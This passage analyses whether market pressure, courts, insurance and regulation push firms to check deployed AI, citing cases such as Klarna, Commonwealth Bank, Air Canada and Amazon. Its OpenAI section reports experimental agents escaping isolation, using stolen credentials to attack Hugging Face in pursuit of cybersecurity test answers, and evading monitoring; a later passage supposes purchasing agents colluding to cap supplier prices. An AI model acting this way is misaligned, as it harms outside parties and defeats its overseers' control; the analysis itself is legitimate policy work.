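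Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal and argued that calls were increasing, with managers answering phones and staff working overtime. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, acknowledging that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors.

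If the union was right, customers waited longer and the affected employees spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs. The bank would eventually have noticed the longer queues, but the union made the problem public sooner. The case is better evidence that organised employees can correct a mistake than that the market can.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed course without that kind of dispute. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, which by late 2025 was doing the work of more than 850 people, according to the company.

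Klarna made it easier for customers to ask for a person, which counts against the fourth claim, that the market does not correct weak controls. Customers notice a bad conversation immediately and can pay another way next time, so Klarna had a commercial reason to act. However, its announcement doesn't show whether anyone checked the assistant's answers more carefully.

### An attack that the victim noticed first

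In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had not deployed them. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when they got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California alleges that about 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

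Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. If so, its isolation failed and its monitoring did not reveal the failure in time for anyone to halt the agents.

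No court has ruled on the state's allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in and clean up after it, although it had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. The deploying firm can ignore this part of the loss in the earlier calculation of how much checking it will pay for. California makes the same argument in legal terms when it objects that other organisations should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments.

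The lawsuit could shift some of that cost back to OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of its unfair competition law, and names two OpenAI organisations as defendants. The penalties would come to $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, either of which could cost far more than the penalties.

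### Did competition cause these failures?

The third claim requires evidence that competitive pressure weakened a firm's controls. The public record of these cases contains a few hints of such pressure, but each has another plausible explanation.

| Case | Closest thing to evidence of competitive pressure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | The stock exchange's programme opened on a fixed date | Whether Knight would have checked the update if it had had more time |
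| Replit | Nothing in its statements about the incident | Why the company had not separated the databases sooner |
| Amazon | A target for developers' use of AI | Whether the target had anything to do with rivals or with the outages |
| Commonwealth Bank | Job cuts after the voice bot arrived | Whether a bank without rivals would have made the same saving |
| Klarna | The chief executive's admission that it had focused too much on cost | Whether Klarna was responding to rivals or simply wanted higher profits |
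| OpenAI | California's allegation that it put growth and rapid development ahead of safety | Whether the allegation is true, and whether rivals were the reason for the hurry |

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked whether they did (*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, 2026). A usage target like this may lead engineers to give an agent work that it isn't ready for. However, Amazon also sells Kiro, its AI coding tool, to other companies and reported strong growth in customers, so it would want its own staff to use the product even if it had no reason to fear falling behind.

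Roytburg reports that Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Fewer people might mean less careful review, but the fact that the job cuts and the outages happened close together doesn't establish this.

California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If the state proves this, the case would be the strongest support for the third claim. If internal messages showed that managers continued because a competitor was about to release a model, they would directly link rivalry to weaker oversight. Without such messages, overconfidence or scientific ambition could also explain the conduct.

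Competition may have had an effect even where no documents show it. In EY's survey, nearly half of large public companies admitted bypassing governance to meet a deployment deadline, but companies have little reason to publish emails that record such decisions. Courts and regulators can demand those emails, which is one reason legal cases may eventually provide better evidence than press reports.

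### What a court can make a firm pay

A firm can't avoid responsibility for an AI system by blaming the system. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

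The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Holding the airline responsible for its chatbot is still important, because otherwise it would have almost no financial reason to check what the chatbot told customers.

Even when a firm is liable, the amount it pays depends on how many people claim. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year and costs each of them C$650, for a total harm of C$650,000. If only 20 customers take the firm to a tribunal and each wins C$812, the firm pays about C$16,000, or 2.5% of the harm. A human check that cost C$50,000 a year and caught most of the errors would prevent far more harm than it cost, but the firm would lose money on it unless the errors also drove customers away.

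Job applicants may never learn that an AI system rejected them. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software employers use for screening, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated. If such claims succeed, screening companies would have a reason to check the applications that their customers never see.

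Some harm may not look like a failure to the firm. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) considers a purchasing agent that, seeking the lowest price, agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. Every buyer would save money, and a manager who judged the agent by its prices might give it more authority. Only the suppliers would have a reason to complain, and they would first have to discover the agreement.

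### Insurance that leaves AI out

Insurance determines who pays when a court awards damages. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have had the option of adding standard wording to general business policies that excludes harm from generative AI. The wording was written by Verisk, which drafts policy language for the industry. In October 2026, insurers were reportedly expecting multimillion-dollar claims over AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI CEOs Could Be Held Liable For Rogue Model Actions* (2026).

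An exclusion can strengthen oversight, since a firm that has to pay for its agent's mistakes gains more from preventing them. But this works only if the firm can pay. A startup with $2 million can't lose more than $2 million, so if its agent causes $10 million of harm, the victims bear at least four-fifths of the loss. The startup may check its agent's work no more carefully than it would if the law capped its liability at a fifth of the harm.

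New types of insurance may give firms more reason to check their AI agents, if the premium depends on how well they do it. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that covers certain losses if an AI system performs worse than expected. To write such a policy, an insurer needs to know how well the system performed at the start, so the firm has to measure errors it might otherwise ignore. A cheap policy that covered every failure regardless of the firm's controls would have the opposite effect, because the firm would gain very little from checking.

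### Duties in force and duties to come

Courts and insurers mostly respond after harm has occurred. Regulations can make weak checking itself costly, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law, is the strongest existing example for the invoice agent. It requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The law makes no exception for work done by an agent. If an agent can enter and approve its own payments, and this creates a reasonable possibility of a large error in the accounts, the company must disclose a material weakness. Investors then learn about the missing control before it causes a loss.

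However, the law protects investors from misleading accounts and does not protect suppliers from mistakes. An agent that underpays 200 small suppliers by $500 each causes $100,000 of harm, which would barely register in the accounts of a company with $1 billion in revenue. An auditor could approve that company's controls while the suppliers were struggling to get their money.

The EU's AI Act sets wider duties for organisations that use AI in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system works, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Until then, an employer that lets an agent reject applicants unsupervised may break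 discrimination or data protection law, but does not face the Act's penalty for failing to assign oversight.

| Cost to the deploying firm | Status in early December 2026 | Can it apply before anyone suffers harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for a chatbot's false statement | In force, as Air Canada found, though the law varies by country | No |
| Disclosure of weak controls over financial reporting | In force for companies listed in the US | Yes |
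| Exclusion of generative AI from business insurance | Available since January 2026, at each insurer's choice | Yes, through lost cover |
| Penalties and court orders against OpenAI | Requested by California, with no ruling | Not tested |
| California's customer service rule | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| The EU's oversight duties for high-risk uses | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring | Yes |

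The California rule in the table will require businesses to try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). If the state enforces the rule, a company that keeps enough staff to comply will no longer have to worry that a rival will undercut it by employing none. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the person will have the authority or knowledge to correct the AI agent.

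The invoice agent would normally fall outside the EU's high-risk category. So even after 2027, much of the routine work that firms are most likely to hand to agents will not be subject to the Act's oversight duties. A firm's main reasons to check that work will still be its own losses and its auditors.

### How far cases can be trusted

Agents have destroyed live data because they had more access than they needed, and at least two companies responded by adding controls. These cases show that some firms correct themselves, but they don't establish how often agents cause damage or how many firms leave their controls unchanged afterwards.

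The main difficulty is that somebody has to make a failure public. Lemkin wrote about his database online, employees spoke to a newspaper about Amazon, and Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers. A firm whose agent overpaid a supplier has no similar reason to tell anyone. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, a researcher who relied on public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of them, even though OpenAI is under unusually close scrutiny.

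Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it gains from drawing attention to these cases, but they may still be genuine. If each case happened at a different firm and 10,000 firms used agents, about 1.9% of them would have had a listed incident. If a million firms used agents, the share would be about 0.019%. The list doesn't show which figure is closer, and both leave out unreported cases.

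Corrections can go unreported too. A company that restores a second approver after a near miss has no need to announce it, and may not want customers to know the approver was missing. Public cases could therefore make markets look better or worse at correcting weak controls than they are.

Rose's airline records were more complete because they included years without an accident. A similar record for AI agents would need to include how much work each firm delegated to them, what controls it had at the time, every serious failure, and who bore the losses. Regulators could then see whether the firms that restored their checks still had them a few years later.
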